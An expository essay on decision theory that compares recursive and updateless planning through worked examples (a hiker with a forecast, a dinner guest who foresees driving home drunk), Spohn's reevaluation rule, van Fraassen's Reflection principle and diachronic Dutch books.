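# Updateless and recursive planning under beliefs about one's own future beliefs

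## Plans, forecasts of one's own beliefs, and when the two procedures agree

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. In the simplest problems the agent chooses only once, but many problems involve a series of choices, and an agent choosing now has to assume something about how it will choose later. Its later choices will depend on what it believes then, so a plan for the whole series depends partly on a forecast of the agent's own future beliefs.

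There are two main procedures for making such a plan. In recursive planning, which economists and philosophers also call sophisticated choice or consistent planning, the agent predicts what it would choose at the last step, then at the step before, and so on back to the present choice. In updateless planning, the agent uses its initial beliefs to choose the best complete rule of behaviour, then follows that rule whatever it observes. In ordinary cases both procedures produce the same plan. They can produce different plans when an agent expects its judgement to fail, forgets what it has done, or deals with someone who predicts its choices. Philosophers disagree about which procedure, if either, a rational agent should use in those cases.

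### Utilities, probabilities and trees

A utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the orthodox theory, on which an agent should prefer the option with the greatest expected utility. Choices between lotteries give the numbers their meaning. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so we can give Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1, and Bangkok then has utility 3/4.

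An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before the observations in question. Conditionalization is the standard rule for updating them. When the agent learns E, it sets its probability for A to its prior probability for A given E, which is P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E). The rule applies only when P(E) is positive.

A decision tree lays out choices and events in the order they occur. Huntley and Troffaes (2011) draw one in *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* for a walker who can give up one unit of utility for a newspaper with tomorrow's weather forecast, then takes a waterproof or leaves it behind, and then meets rain or dry weather. Squares mark the walker's choices, circles mark events, and every branch ends in a payoff. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does after each possible observation, for example "buy the paper,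 and take the waterproof only if it predicts rain". The walker has six policies, four that include buying the paper and two that don't.

This account leaves open which probabilities belong with an act. Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it would bring about. *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) gives CDT's formula as U(A) = Σ P(K) u(A, K), where each K is a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. P(K) is the same whichever act is being assessed. Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by how good the world probably is, given that one does it, so it weights outcomes by their probability conditional on the act.

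CDT and EDT can disagree when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. Suppose a hiker values a dry hike at 10, a wet one at −10 and a day at home at 0, and thinks there is a 30% chance that today will be dry. According to her diary, when she went hiking on mornings like this, the day turned out dry six times in ten, perhaps because she responds to cues in the sky that she cannot name. Under EDT, the hike is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, so she should go. Under CDT, it is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4, because her decision to hike does not affect the weather, so she should stay at home. When acts provide no evidence about things they do not cause, the two theories give the same values. Either theory can be used to evaluate a single act or a whole policy, so the dispute between CDT and EDT is separate from the one between recursive and updateless planning.

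### Where the two procedures come from

*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz 1955) introduced consistent planning to economics. Strotz imagined a person who has a fixed stock of goods to consume over a period of years and gives less weight to a pleasure the further off it is. The person draws up the best schedule of consumption by today's weights. A year later all the dates are nearer, their relative weights have usually shifted, and the old schedule no longer looks best. Strotz found that the person always confirms the old plan only if they discount at a constant rate, which he called the "harmony case". They then weigh 1957 against 1958 the same way in 1957 as they did in 1956.

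A person who foresees that their later self will depart from their current plan can precommit by removing the later options or attaching a penalty to them. Alternatively, they can look for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow", which Strotz called consistent planning. Strotz left out risk and uncertainty, so in his model the later self departs from the plan because its desires have changed. The same backward reasoning works when beliefs change instead.

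Updateless planning is much younger. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009), an online post, proposed a decision algorithm for an artificial agent that never explicitly updates its probabilities on what it observes. When the algorithm receives an input, it evaluates what would follow from responding to that input with each possible output, across all the possible worlds the agent cares about. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, an online chronology, the post appeared on 13 August 2009 and did not yet use the word "updateless". *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes a later version that selects whole policies. Before any input arrives, the algorithm computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and stores the best one, f\*. When input X arrives, it returns f\*(X) without calculating expected utility again.

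Philosophers had already discussed a closely related idea called resolute choice, in which the agent sticks at every step to the strategy it first judged best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if the agent is free at a later choice point to choose by its preferences at the time, it is hard to see what it could mean to choose against those preferences for the sake of an old plan. If the agent values keeping its commitments, that value belongs in the utilities of the outcomes, and its preferences already reflect it. Defenders of resolute choice may mean something else by "choice point" and treat the later steps as already settled. Either way, the objection doesn't apply when the plan and the later preferences lead to the same act.

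### A hike and a forecast

Suppose now that the chance of rain is 0.4 and that the hiker will see a forecast before she decides. The forecast is right on 80% of wet days and 80% of dry days. The payoffs are still 10 for a dry hike, −10 for a wet one and 0 for staying at home. Staying at home is therefore as good as a hike with an even chance of rain, so she should hike whenever she thinks dry weather is more likely than rain.

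A recursive planner first works out what she would do after each forecast. The probability of a dry forecast is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. After a dry forecast, the probability of a dry day is 0.48 / 0.56, or about 0.86, and a hike has an expected utility of about 7.14, so she predicts that she would go. The probability of a rain forecast is 0.44. After a rain forecast, the probability of a dry day is 0.12 / 0.44, or about 0.27, and a hike has an expected utility of about −4.55, so she predicts that she would stay at home. Her expected utility before the forecast is therefore 0.56 × 7.14 + 0.44 × 0 = 4.

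An updateless planner lists the four policies and scores each by the prior alone, without considering what she will believe after the forecast. Under the prior, a dry forecast on a dry day has probability 0.48, a dry forecast on a wet day 0.08, a rain forecast on a dry day 0.12, and a rain forecast on a wet day 0.32. Hiking after a dry forecast adds 0.48 × 10 − 0.08 × 10 = 4 to a policy's value. Hiking after a rain forecast adds 0.12 × 10 − 0.32 × 10 = −2.

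| Policy | Part from a dry forecast | Part from a rain forecast | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hike whatever the forecast | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Hike only on a dry forecast | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Hike only on a rain forecast | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Stay at home whatever the forecast | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both planners hike only on a dry forecast, and both expect 4. Without a forecast, the hiker could choose only the policies in the first and last rows of the table, and the better one has an expected value of 2. The forecast is therefore worth 2 to her, and she should buy it at any lower price. More generally, I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent who maximizes expected utility and conditionalizes never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before a decision. This is because the agent can always ignore the evidence, so looking at it adds policies without removing any.

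### Why the answers coincide

Write π for a policy, o for an observation, s for a state of the world and π(o) for the act under that policy after o. The value of the policy is

V(π) = Σₒ P(o) × [ Σₛ P(s | o) × u(π(o), s) ].

The policy's value is a sum with one term for each observation, and the term for o depends on the policy only through the act π(o). One can therefore maximize the sum by maximizing each term separately. The expression in square brackets is what a recursive planner maximizes on reaching o, since P(s | o) is her probability for s after conditionalizing. The factor P(o) makes the term smaller without affecting which act is best. In the example, a hike on a dry forecast counts for 7.14 in the recursive calculation and about 4 in the updateless one, which multiplies 7.14 by 0.56, the probability of a dry forecast.

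For longer series, the same argument applies at each step, working backward from the end of the tree. In *Strategic Rationality*, Spohn gives two formulas for the standard case, one that scores a whole strategy at once and one that builds up its value step by step, and notes that they are strictly equivalent.

Wei Dai gives a ten-step example of the same thing. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the algorithm must state a probability that the ball will be red, and afterwards it receives the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. The best policy is to state the proportion of red among the balls still in the urn, which is 5/10 at first, then 4/9 if a red ball has been drawn, and so on. A Bayesian who updated after each draw would give the same answers, but the algorithm reaches them purely by comparing functions from histories to predictions.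 The total score is about −7.98 in the post's sample run and would be the same in any other, because the probabilities given to the colours that come up always multiply to 1/252, and there are 252 equally likely orders in which the colours can appear.

Dynamic consistency is the property that the plan judged best in advance is still judged best when each of its steps is due. Rankings among the other plans may reverse. At the outset, hiking whatever the forecast (worth 2) beats staying at home whatever the forecast (worth 0), but after a rain forecast, staying at home beats hiking. Pitis (2019) allows for such reversals in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, which adopts dynamic consistency as an axiom for artificial agents. The axiom requires the ranking of plans to stay the same before and after the agent acts, but lets it change once the agent finds out which state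 the act has led to.

### What the agreement depends on

The derivation relied on the agent forming her later beliefs by conditionalization. An agent who foresees that she will do this also satisfies Reflection, the principle that one's current probability for A, on the supposition that one will later give A probability r, should be r. Suppose instead that the hiker knows she will ignore the forecast and still think a dry day 60% likely. A recursive planner must then predict that she will hike whatever the forecast, so her plan is worth 2, while the updateless plan is still worth 4.

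The agent also must not forget anything. If it cannot tell two points in the tree apart, it has to follow the same instruction at both, so it can no longer set each term of the sum separately. A hiker who reads the forecast in the evening but has forgotten it by morning has only the two policies she would have had without a forecast.

For the two procedures to agree, outcomes must also depend on what the agent does, not on its plan or on anyone's prediction of it. Huntley and Troffaes assume that choices don't affect the probabilities of events. Spohn assumes less. He lets acts influence later events, and rules out only that an event depends on a later act. To see how the procedures can disagree without this condition, suppose the route in the example has a hut that adds 5 to the value of a hike. Its keeper opens it only on days with a dry forecast, and only if he has correctly predicted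 that the hiker would also come on a rain forecast. The policy of hiking whatever the forecast now gains 0.56 × 5 = 2.8 and is worth 4.8. But when the forecast is rain, the hut is shut and a hike is still worth −4.55, so a recursive planner stays at home. The keeper foresees this and never opens the hut, so the planner gets 4. Her payoff after a dry forecast now depends on what she would do after a rain forecast, so the sum no longer splits into independent terms.

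The tree must also contain every observation the agent might make, each with a probability above zero. If P(o) is zero, the term for o vanishes from the sum, so every act after o looks equally good at the planning stage, including acts the agent would reject once she observed o. If the agent has never thought of o, the policy has no instruction for it and the recursive planner has no forecast of her own response.

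Finally, the tree has to end, because backward reasoning needs a last step to start from. Suppose a prize is worth n units if the agent claims it on day n, and there is no final day. Claiming a day later is always better, but an agent who waits forever gets nothing, so no policy is best. Discounting can take the place of an ending. If each day of delay discounts the prize by a fifth, days 4 and 5 tie for best, and waiting past day 5 makes the agent worse off. Pitis derives a general form of discounting from seven axioms for an agent with an infinite future. In this form, the weight on the future may even rise at particular steps, provided there is discounting in the long run.

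The agreement between the two procedures also assumes that the agent's basic desires stay fixed and that it maximizes expected utility. The first assumption fails in Strotz's model. Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* includes stable desires among the conditions under which one would expect planning and acting to agree, along with conditionalizing and knowing that one will conditionalize and choose rationally at each step. To see why the second assumption matters, consider Huntley and Troffaes's example of an agent who rejects an option only if another available option is better however things turn out. At the first step, this agent can take Z or go on to a choice between X and Y. Z is better than X in every case, while Y is better than either of them in some cases and worse in others. Looking over the whole tree, the agent rejects X and keeps Y and Z. Once it has passed up Z, no remaining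 option is better than X in every case, so X becomes acceptable again. The agent's whole-plan answer therefore differs from its step-by-step answer, even though its beliefs and desires haven't changed.

### Four senses of "coherent"

Writers on these problems often ask whether a way of planning is coherent, and they can have four different things in mind.

They may mean that the procedure has an answer. If there are finitely many policies, at least one has the highest value, but there is no best policy for the prize without a final day.

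They may mean that the agent can carry out the answer. Schwarz calls a plan "rationally choosable" if the agent could rationally settle on it, supposing that settling on it now ensured it would be followed. He calls a plan "rationally implementable" if the agent could rationally take each step when it comes. The standard example is Ulysses, who must sail past the Sirens. He would most like to sail unbound, hear them and go home, but he knows that once he hears them he will want to stay on their island forever. That plan is choosable but not implementable. The best plan he can carry out is to be tied to the mast.

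A third meaning is that the agent's choices never add up to a sure loss, which is a result the agent itself considers worse, however the world turns out, than what another policy in the same tree would have given it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Skyrms argued in 1993 that an agent who maximizes expected utility but plans to learn in some way other than conditionalization will accept a sure loss in some specially built situations. Peter Hammond used similar reasoning to defend expected utility itself. Both arguments are limited because they assume a recursive planner, and Edward McClennen and Mark Machina, who defend other theories of choice, answered Hammond by rejecting that assumption. An updateless planner who foresees the whole series of offers would also avoid Skyrms's sure loss, because the policy of accepting them all is worse, judged by the prior, than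 the policy of declining them.

The last meaning is that the earlier self has no wish to bind the later one. This is the most demanding of the four in practice, and an agent can fail it without suffering a sure loss. The hiker who will ignore the forecast expects 2 units instead of the 4 she could expect by heeding it, so she would give up almost 2 units today to make herself do so. She is not certain to lose by ignoring it, since 12% of the time the forecast is for rain but the day is dry, and she has a good hike that the better policy would have prevented. Ulysses, who also wants to bind his later self, is in a worse position because being bound causes him discomfort and humiliation that he would have avoided if he could have trusted himself to sail on.

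## Driving to a party: planning around a foreseen bad judgement

A guest is invited to dinner at a house in the country. There is no public transport, so he can drive there or take a cab. The wine will be good and he knows that he will drink a lot of it. If he drives there, he will have to choose at the end of the evening between driving home and calling a cab. He knows that the cab will then seem expensive and that fetching the car another day will seem like a lot of trouble. He will think that the police are elsewhere and that he is no more likely than usual to have an accident, so he will drive home. While he is sober, he thinks this judgement is silly.

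In Spohn's example, taking a cab both ways is worth −40 to the guest, whether he judges it sober or drunk. If he drives there and takes a cab home, the evening is worth −30, again by either judgement. If he also drives home, it is worth −5 by his drunken judgement and −50 by his sober one. The guest accurately predicts what he will choose, but has difficulty deciding what that choice is worth.

### Three plans for the same evening

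A recursive planner starts with the last choice. At midnight, with his car outside, the guest will compare −5 with −30 and drive. If he uses that −5 when he plans in the afternoon, taking the car leads to −5 and taking a cab leads to −40, so he drives both ways. The hiker with the weather forecast reasoned the same way, and it worked for her because the forecast was going to improve her beliefs.

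Spohn still predicts that the guest will drive home if he has his car, but instead values this by the guest's sober judgement, at −50. A cab both ways is worth −40, so the guest should order the cab.

An updateless planner compares whole policies by the beliefs he holds in the afternoon. He has three policies to compare, because a guest who arrives by cab has to leave by cab. Driving both ways is worth −50, taking a cab both ways −40, and driving there and taking a cab home −30. Spohn leaves the last and best policy out of his comparison because the guest won't carry it out. At midnight the guest will think that driving home is better than taking a cab by 25.

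| Procedure | Plan | Sober value of the plan | What the guest does | Sober value of what he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion that trusts the drunken valuation | Drive both ways | −50 | Drives both ways | −50 |
| Recursion with a sober valuation | Cab both ways | −40 | Takes a cab both ways | −40 |
| Updateless planning | Drive there, cab home | −30 | Drives both ways | −50 |

In Schwarz's terms, the updateless plan is rationally choosable but not rationally implementable. The guest should still consider it, because he might keep to it anyway. If he thinks the chance of that is q, setting out by car is worth −30q − 50(1 − q). This is better than the cab's −40 when q is above one half, so a guest who keeps such resolutions two times in three should take his car.

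The guest could also bind himself by handing over his keys at the door, if the host will keep them until the next day. He can then drive there, take a cab home and end the evening at −30. He should give up as much as 10 for this service. Strotz treated precommitment and consistent planning as two different remedies, but Spohn counts precommitment as a case of consistent planning, because handing over the keys is another early step that changes which choices the guest will face later.

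### How Spohn's rule works

Spohn makes policies depend on the agent's later state of mind instead of on external events such as a dry forecast. A state of mind here means the beliefs and desires the agent will have when the next choice is due. Learning from a forecast is a special case, and the scheme also covers forgetting, education, boredom, drugs and brainwashing. People already plan around such changes. They write things down before they forget them, and someone who has given up smoking may refuse a cigarette he would enjoy, because he fears wanting the next one.

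The rule starts with what Spohn calls the consistency constraint, which lets the agent choose only among policies whose later parts he will think best when the time comes to carry them out. In the party example, this leaves "car, then drive home" and "cab, then cab home". Spohn takes the constraint from Strotz and regards it as "obligatory and beyond dispute". Edward McClennen, who defends resolute choice, disputes it, and the toxin puzzle gives him a stronger case than the party example does.

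The agent then ranks his possible later states of mind. Having observed more makes a state superior, other things equal, and having forgotten something makes it inferior. The ranking is a partial order, so some pairs of states are unranked. No state is superior to itself, and if state A is superior to B and B is superior to C, then A is superior to C.

For each later state, the agent next works out what Spohn calls its positive counterpart, the state he would have reached if he had avoided every change for the worse and taken every available change for the better. The counterpart of the drunken guest is the guest as he was in the afternoon. A traveller who has just read a map is his own counterpart. Sometimes the counterpart is a state that nobody will ever be in. For instance, the wine may make the guest both reckless and better company, and then the counterpart is a state in which he is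 better company but not reckless. Only available improvements count, because the guest could always have become someone wiser, and he can't plan his journey home from that person's point of view.

If the agent passes up a chance to observe something, he could have reached any of several better-informed states, and the counterpart is an average of them, weighted by their probabilities. The general formula allows for this. Let pᵢ be the probability that act a leads to state i, sᵢ what the agent will do from there, and qᵢⱼ the probability that he would have reached the superior state j instead. Then

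EU(a) = Σᵢ pᵢ × Σⱼ qᵢⱼ × EUᵢⱼ(sᵢ),

where EUᵢⱼ is expected utility by the lights of state j. Spohn calls this step the principle of reevaluation. In the dinner example each sum has a single term, which is −50 for the car and −40 for the cab. The actual later state fixes what the agent will do, and its counterpart fixes how much that is worth.

With more steps, the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. If an agent faces four choices in a row and could be in either of two states of mind after each choice except the last, there are 56 nested decision situations. Spohn doubts that anyone has ever fully planned this way.

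### Who ranks the later selves?

The plan depends on how the agent ranks his possible states, but Spohn does not define this ranking. He treats superiority as a primitive notion that expresses the agent's own assessment. This is open to a charge of circularity. If a superior state is one in which the agent would choose better, he must know which choices are better before he can rank the states, yet the ranking was supposed to help him find that out. He also cannot let his later selves rank themselves, because the drunk guest will say his judgement is as good as ever.

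For changes of belief, present probabilities are enough to break the circle. If a safe drive home is worth 0 and a mishap, meaning an accident or a police check, is worth −500, then the drunken valuation of −5 corresponds to a 1% probability of a mishap and the sober valuation of −50 to a 10% probability. This split is an addition to the example, chosen to reproduce its figures. In the afternoon, even supposing that at midnight he will think a mishap 1% likely, the guest still thinks it 10% likely, because after so much wine he would feel that confident whether the night was safe or dangerous. The hiker, supposing that the forecast will make her 86% confident of a dry day, thinks a dry day 86% likely. So an agent can trust a later state of belief if his present probabilities, supposing that he will be in that state, match the ones he would then have.

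Once he has these conditional probabilities, he no longer needs the ranking. Write δ for a later state of mind, a(δ) for what the agent will do in it, and h for a way the world might be. The present value of his predicted behaviour is

Σ P(δ) × P(h | δ) × u(a(δ), h),

summed over every δ and h. Where the later state passes the test, P(h | δ) is also the probability that the agent will then give to h, so he gets the same total as if he had trusted his later valuation. Where it fails the test, the formula keeps to his present judgement, as Spohn wants. Spohn points out that such a match may come about by accident, so a change of belief can pass the test without being an improvement. That is right, but an accidental match leads to the same total, and the planner needs only the total.

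The test assumes that the agent's present beliefs are sound. A guest who first thinks about the journey home after his second bottle can go through the same questions and find that he agrees with the judgement he expects to make at midnight. He cannot tell from his probabilities that he should have asked earlier.

Changes of desire are harder. Spohn hated beer until he was 35 and then learned to like it. If a man of 30 hates beer and expects to like it at 40, he can't use his probabilities to decide whether a lifetime's supply is worth having, because he isn't uncertain about any fact. Spohn suggests some considerations, such as whether a taste is becoming more refined, and whether the agent brought the change about himself or had it forced on him. He regards most changes that come with age as neither better nor worse, and values the later state by its own standards. In Spohn's account, by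 contrast, Strotz's impatient consumer, who revises his plan every year, values his later conduct by his present desires. Each of these verdicts is plausible, but they rest on a prior opinion about which desires are better, so here the ranking is primitive.

### Reflection and the bookmaker

The test for beliefs is a version of Reflection, which van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, defends as a requirement on every rational person. He had first proposed it in 1984. In symbols, with Pₜ for the agent's probability at a later time t, the principle is

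P(A | Pₜ(A) = r) = r.

The guest violates it. His present probability of a mishap, given that he will later think it 1% likely, is 10%.

The original argument that this is a fault used a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable when he makes each one, but that together lose him money however things turn out. A diachronic Dutch book spreads the bets over time. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) gives the general recipe, which we can apply to the guest. We assume he will drive both ways. He thinks there is an 80% chance that he will be overconfident by midnight, when his probability of a mishap will have fallen to 1%, and a 20% chance that the wine will run out and leave him clear-headed.

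Before dinner, a bookmaker sells the guest a bet for $100 that pays $1,000 if he has a mishap. If he stays clear-headed, the bet is off and he gets his $100 back. The price is fair, because before dinner he thinks a mishap is 10% likely if he becomes overconfident. The bookmaker also offers a side bet on which the guest wins $18 if he becomes overconfident and loses $72 if he doesn't. This too is fair, since 0.8 × 18 = 0.2 × 72. At midnight, if the guest has become overconfident, the bookmaker offers to buy from him, for $10, a bet that pays $1,000 if he has a mishap. The guest now thinks a mishap is 1% likely, so he finds this price fair as well.

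| What happens | First bet | Side bet | Midnight bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, mishap | +900 | +18 | −990 | −72 |
| Overconfident, no mishap | −100 | +18 | +10 | −72 |
| Clear-headed | 0 | −72 | none | −72 |

The guest has in effect bought a ticket for $100 and sold it back for $10. The side bet spreads the $90 loss so that he also loses if he stays clear-headed. In general, if d is the probability of reaching the later state, n the present conditional probability and r the later probability, the agent loses d × (n − r) per dollar at stake. If r is greater than n, the bookmaker takes the other side of every bet.

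Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher objected that an agent would foresee such a series of bets and refuse the opening ones. The guest would do so if he planned as Spohn recommends. He would predict that he will accept the midnight bet, add up the whole series by his sober judgement, get a total of −72 and decline. An updateless planner would decline too. Briggs thinks Skyrms answered this objection in 1993, and looks for the flaw in the argument elsewhere.

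A change of taste allows a similar trick. Van Fraassen imagines a boy, Pierino, who thinks one block is worth three marbles but knows that in a year he will think one marble is worth three blocks. He sells three marbles for one block now and buys three marbles back next year for nine blocks. Each trade seems fair to him when he makes it, but he ends up with the same number of marbles and eight fewer blocks.

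By 1995, however, van Fraassen no longer wanted to base his argument on bets. He imagines a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news and revises it in the morning by fixed procedures, which will bring the figure below 20% whatever data come in overnight. We can see that these procedures are defective without showing that the forecaster would lose money on bets. Van Fraassen draws a General Reflection Principle from such cases: an agent's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions he thinks he may later hold.

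The exact formula follows if the agent has precise probabilities and applies the general principle to expected values as well. Take a bet that pays 1 − r if A is true and −r if A is false, and that is off unless the agent's later probability for A is exactly r. Whatever his later probability is, he will then expect nothing from this bet. All his possible later expectations are zero, so his present expectation must be zero too:

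(1 − r) × P(A and Pₜ(A) = r) − r × P(not-A and Pₜ(A) = r) = 0.

Rearranging this gives Reflection. The guest now expects the bet to gain him 0.99 × 0.08 − 0.01 × 0.72 = 0.072 per dollar staked, or $72 on a stake of $1,000, which is the amount the bookmaker took from him.

The forecaster is a good example in support of the principle, but his job is to revise his opinions well. The guest expects to hold his midnight opinion even though he doesn't defend it as the product of a good procedure.

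### A drug, a magician and the Sirens

Critics of Reflection have described many people who violate it and seem perfectly sensible. David Christensen (1991) imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes anyone who takes it 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone about to take it knows they will soon have this confidence, so Reflection requires them to have it already. That is absurd, because the drug's effect on their beliefs is no evidence about their arms. Christensen concluded that in some cases it would be "downright stupid" to satisfy the principle.

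In an example from Maher (1992), a magician called Persi is going to tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90% sure that he knows, and if he doesn't, he will guess. He is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he tells you. Your present probability for heads, given that you will become certain of heads, should be 0.95, which is the 90% chance that he knows plus half of the 10% chance that he is guessing. Under Reflection, it would have to be 1. Persi's word is good evidence, but you will give it slightly too much weight.

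Ulysses is the oldest of these cases. In most discussions he fears a change in what he wants, but van Fraassen is more interested in a change of belief. Ulysses now thinks that steering towards the rocks would be a disaster, but he expects that once he hears the song he will think it leads to peace and happiness. If he is rational and violates Reflection, the principle is false. Van Fraassen denies that Ulysses can violate Reflection and still be rational, and he has two replies to those who disagree.

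He argues that an extreme enough change leaves the person with no opinions at all. What people say in their sleep, under torture or after hypnosis does not express what they think. Reflection does not apply to a time when one will be dead or, by extension, too disabled to form a judgement.

If the person will still be able to form judgements, van Fraassen appeals to their integrity. He describes a scientist who discovers that philosophical materialism is caused by a dietary deficiency, and that she will have this deficiency for the next five years. Asked whether she will become a materialist, she should reply that she has had fair warning and will take care to change her mind only for good reasons. He compares her to people who predict rain from the pain in their chilblains. When their chilblains get worse, they wait for more pain before predicting rain. The scientist can correct for her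 new inclinations in the same way. If the deficiency destroys even that ability, she is disabled and the other reply applies.

Drinking falls somewhere between these replies, as van Fraassen admits. One of his own examples is a man who is confident that he can drive home after drinking heavily. Maher had described someone who is sure that ten drinks will make him overconfident and who regards the overconfidence as his own opinion. Van Fraassen calls this unrealistic, because nobody can be sure what ten drinks will do, and they may well make the drinker gloomy. But the guest doesn't need to be sure, since an 80% chance was enough in the betting example.

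Spohn finds both replies unconvincing. He thinks the appeal to disability depends on too narrow a view of personal identity over time. The appeal to integrity seems to him very close to a restriction that Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1988, under which Reflection holds only for changes that the agent regards as reasonable.

Even if we agree that the guest will have no real opinions at midnight, he will still drive home, and his plan has to allow for that drive, worth −50. If he resolves to keep his sober opinion through the evening and succeeds, he will take a cab home, and the −30 plan is open to him after all. Whether he can succeed depends on him and on how the wine affects him. A principle about what he ought to believe can't settle that, and he would be unwise to assume the answer when he decides whether to take his car.

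### Incoherence and self-doubt

If these people are sensible, something must be wrong with the Dutch book against them. Christensen argued that a Dutch book made of bets at different times doesn't show inconsistency, because someone who believes A today and not-A tomorrow is no more inconsistent than two people who disagree. Briggs thinks this goes too far, because inference and planning require a person's earlier and later beliefs to fit together better than two strangers' beliefs do. Briggs also wants to keep the Dutch book argument for conditionalization, which uses bets at different times too.

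On Briggs's account, Reflection holds if the agent is certain that he will conditionalize and that the evidence he conditionalizes on will be true. With a few idealizing assumptions, this qualified principle follows from the probability calculus. For example, suppose a scientist at a small-town university thinks she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and for good reasons. If she expects to respond correctly to true evidence, she has to lower her confidence now. The principle does not apply to the taker of LSQ, Persi's listener or the dinner guest, because they do not meet its conditions.

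For agents who don't meet the conditions, Briggs offers a corrected formula, P(A | Pₜ(A) = r) = r − D, where D is the amount by which the agent expects r to exceed the probability his evidence will justify. D is 0.05 for Persi's listener and −0.09 for the guest. The formula is a theorem, so it cannot rule out any coherent set of beliefs. It is useful because it shows that an agent who is nearly certain of conditionalizing on true evidence should come close to satisfying Reflection.

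Briggs finds the flaw in the Dutch book by holding a set of bets fixed and asking how the agent would have done in other possible worlds, including those where he would have had different beliefs and refused the bets. The bets reveal incoherence if the agent loses in every world. A Dutch book requires only that he lose in every world where his beliefs would lead him to accept the bets.

Suppose the guest in fact stays clear-headed. He has made the two bets before dinner, nobody offers him a third, and he loses $72. If he had instead become overconfident and had a mishap, the same two bets would have won him $900 and $18. The bets show that he suspects himself of future incoherence, which Briggs calls self-doubt. They do not show that his beliefs are incoherent, because there is a possible world in which the bets make money.

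Someone who actually fails to conditionalize is in a different position. In the Dutch book against such an agent, the later bet depends on the agent learning some fact E, and Briggs assumes that the agent can't be mistaken about E. If the agent has learned E, only worlds in which E is true are relevant, and the agent loses in all of them.

If the guest gets drunk and his probability drops to 1% without any evidence, he is incoherent over time, but his sober prediction that this would happen was still reasonable. Briggs allows that a person may knowingly choose such a lapse, if a drug or a conversation is worth the damage to their beliefs, and should then expect it. This supports the afternoon reasoning of Spohn's guest. He has no reason to raise his opinion of his midnight judgement, and he can plan on the assumption that it will be bad.

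### Distrusting a signal and distrusting oneself

An agent may also distrust the information he will receive, which is easy to confuse with distrust of his own later judgement. Noor and Yang (September 2026) formalize distrust of a source in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*. In their model, an "experiment" is a table that gives the probability of each signal in each state of the world. The agent is told that a signal comes from experiment σ. He gives this account a degree of trust τ and an alternative account ρ the remaining 1 − τ. He then updates by Bayes's rule, using the mixture τσ + (1 − τ)ρ in place of σ.

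Suppose the host keeps a breathalyser by the door. According to its label, it shows green for 90% of people who are fit to drive and 10% of those who aren't. The guest thinks there is a 60% chance that the label is right and a 40% chance that the device is stuck on green. His probability of seeing green is therefore 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 = 0.94 if he is fit and 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.46 if he isn't. If he starts with a 50% probability of being fit, a green light raises it to 0.94 / (0.94 + 0.46), or about 67%. Someone who fully trusted the label would go to 90%. The green light also lowers the guest's trust in the label from 60% to about 43%, because a stuck device is more likely to show green than a working one.

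Noor and Yang show that such an agent breaks the rule of ordinary Bayesian updating that making a signal rarer by the same proportion in every state doesn't change what it implies. The ratios between the signal's probabilities stay the same, so an agent who fully trusts the source draws the same conclusion as before. An agent with limited trust may not, because a very unlikely signal makes him suspect the source. In their example, a text message asking for money causes worry if it comes from a relative but looks like a scam if it comes from an acquaintance.

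In their appendix, Noor and Yang consider an agent who maximizes expected utility before and after a signal, with the same utilities throughout. They prove that he is dynamically consistent if and only if his later beliefs come from Bayes's rule applied to some experiment as he subjectively perceives it. His preferences among bets on signals and states before the signal arrives uniquely determine that experiment. Noor and Yang describe the result as folk wisdom that Paolo Ghirardato first formalized in 2002, so the new part of the paper is the analysis of trust.

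This theorem implies that someone can distrust a source and still want to follow the plan he made. The guest who half trusts the breathalyser may look too cautious to anyone who believes the label. But if he plans on being 67% confident after a green light, and is 67% confident when he sees one, he will still want to do what he planned, because his doubts about the device haven't changed.

Noor and Yang write about outside sources, but the theorem can also apply to the guest's own later state of mind if we treat his overconfidence at midnight as the signal. In the afternoon he thinks this signal is equally likely on safe and dangerous nights, so it should leave his probability of a mishap at 10%. For Bayes's rule to lower that probability to 1%, he would have to think the feeling eleven times as likely on a safe night as on a dangerous one. He will act at midnight as though he thought so,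 although he doesn't think so in the afternoon. His later belief therefore does not come from the experiment that his advance preferences determine, and the theorem rules out dynamic consistency. This means he would make some choice differently when planning for the case where he feels confident than when he actually feels confident. The choice between the car and the cab home is an example.

The guest could avoid the conflict if he remembered at midnight that he was going to feel fit to drive whether or not he was, so the feeling is no evidence that he is. The probability would then stay at 10%, and he would call a cab and end the evening at −30. This remedy works only when the conflict comes from a change in beliefs, because the theorem assumes that the agent's utilities never change. It would not help a Ulysses who still knows that the rocks will wreck his ship but no longer minds once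 he hears the song.

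## The toxin puzzle: a reward for a plan that need not be carried out

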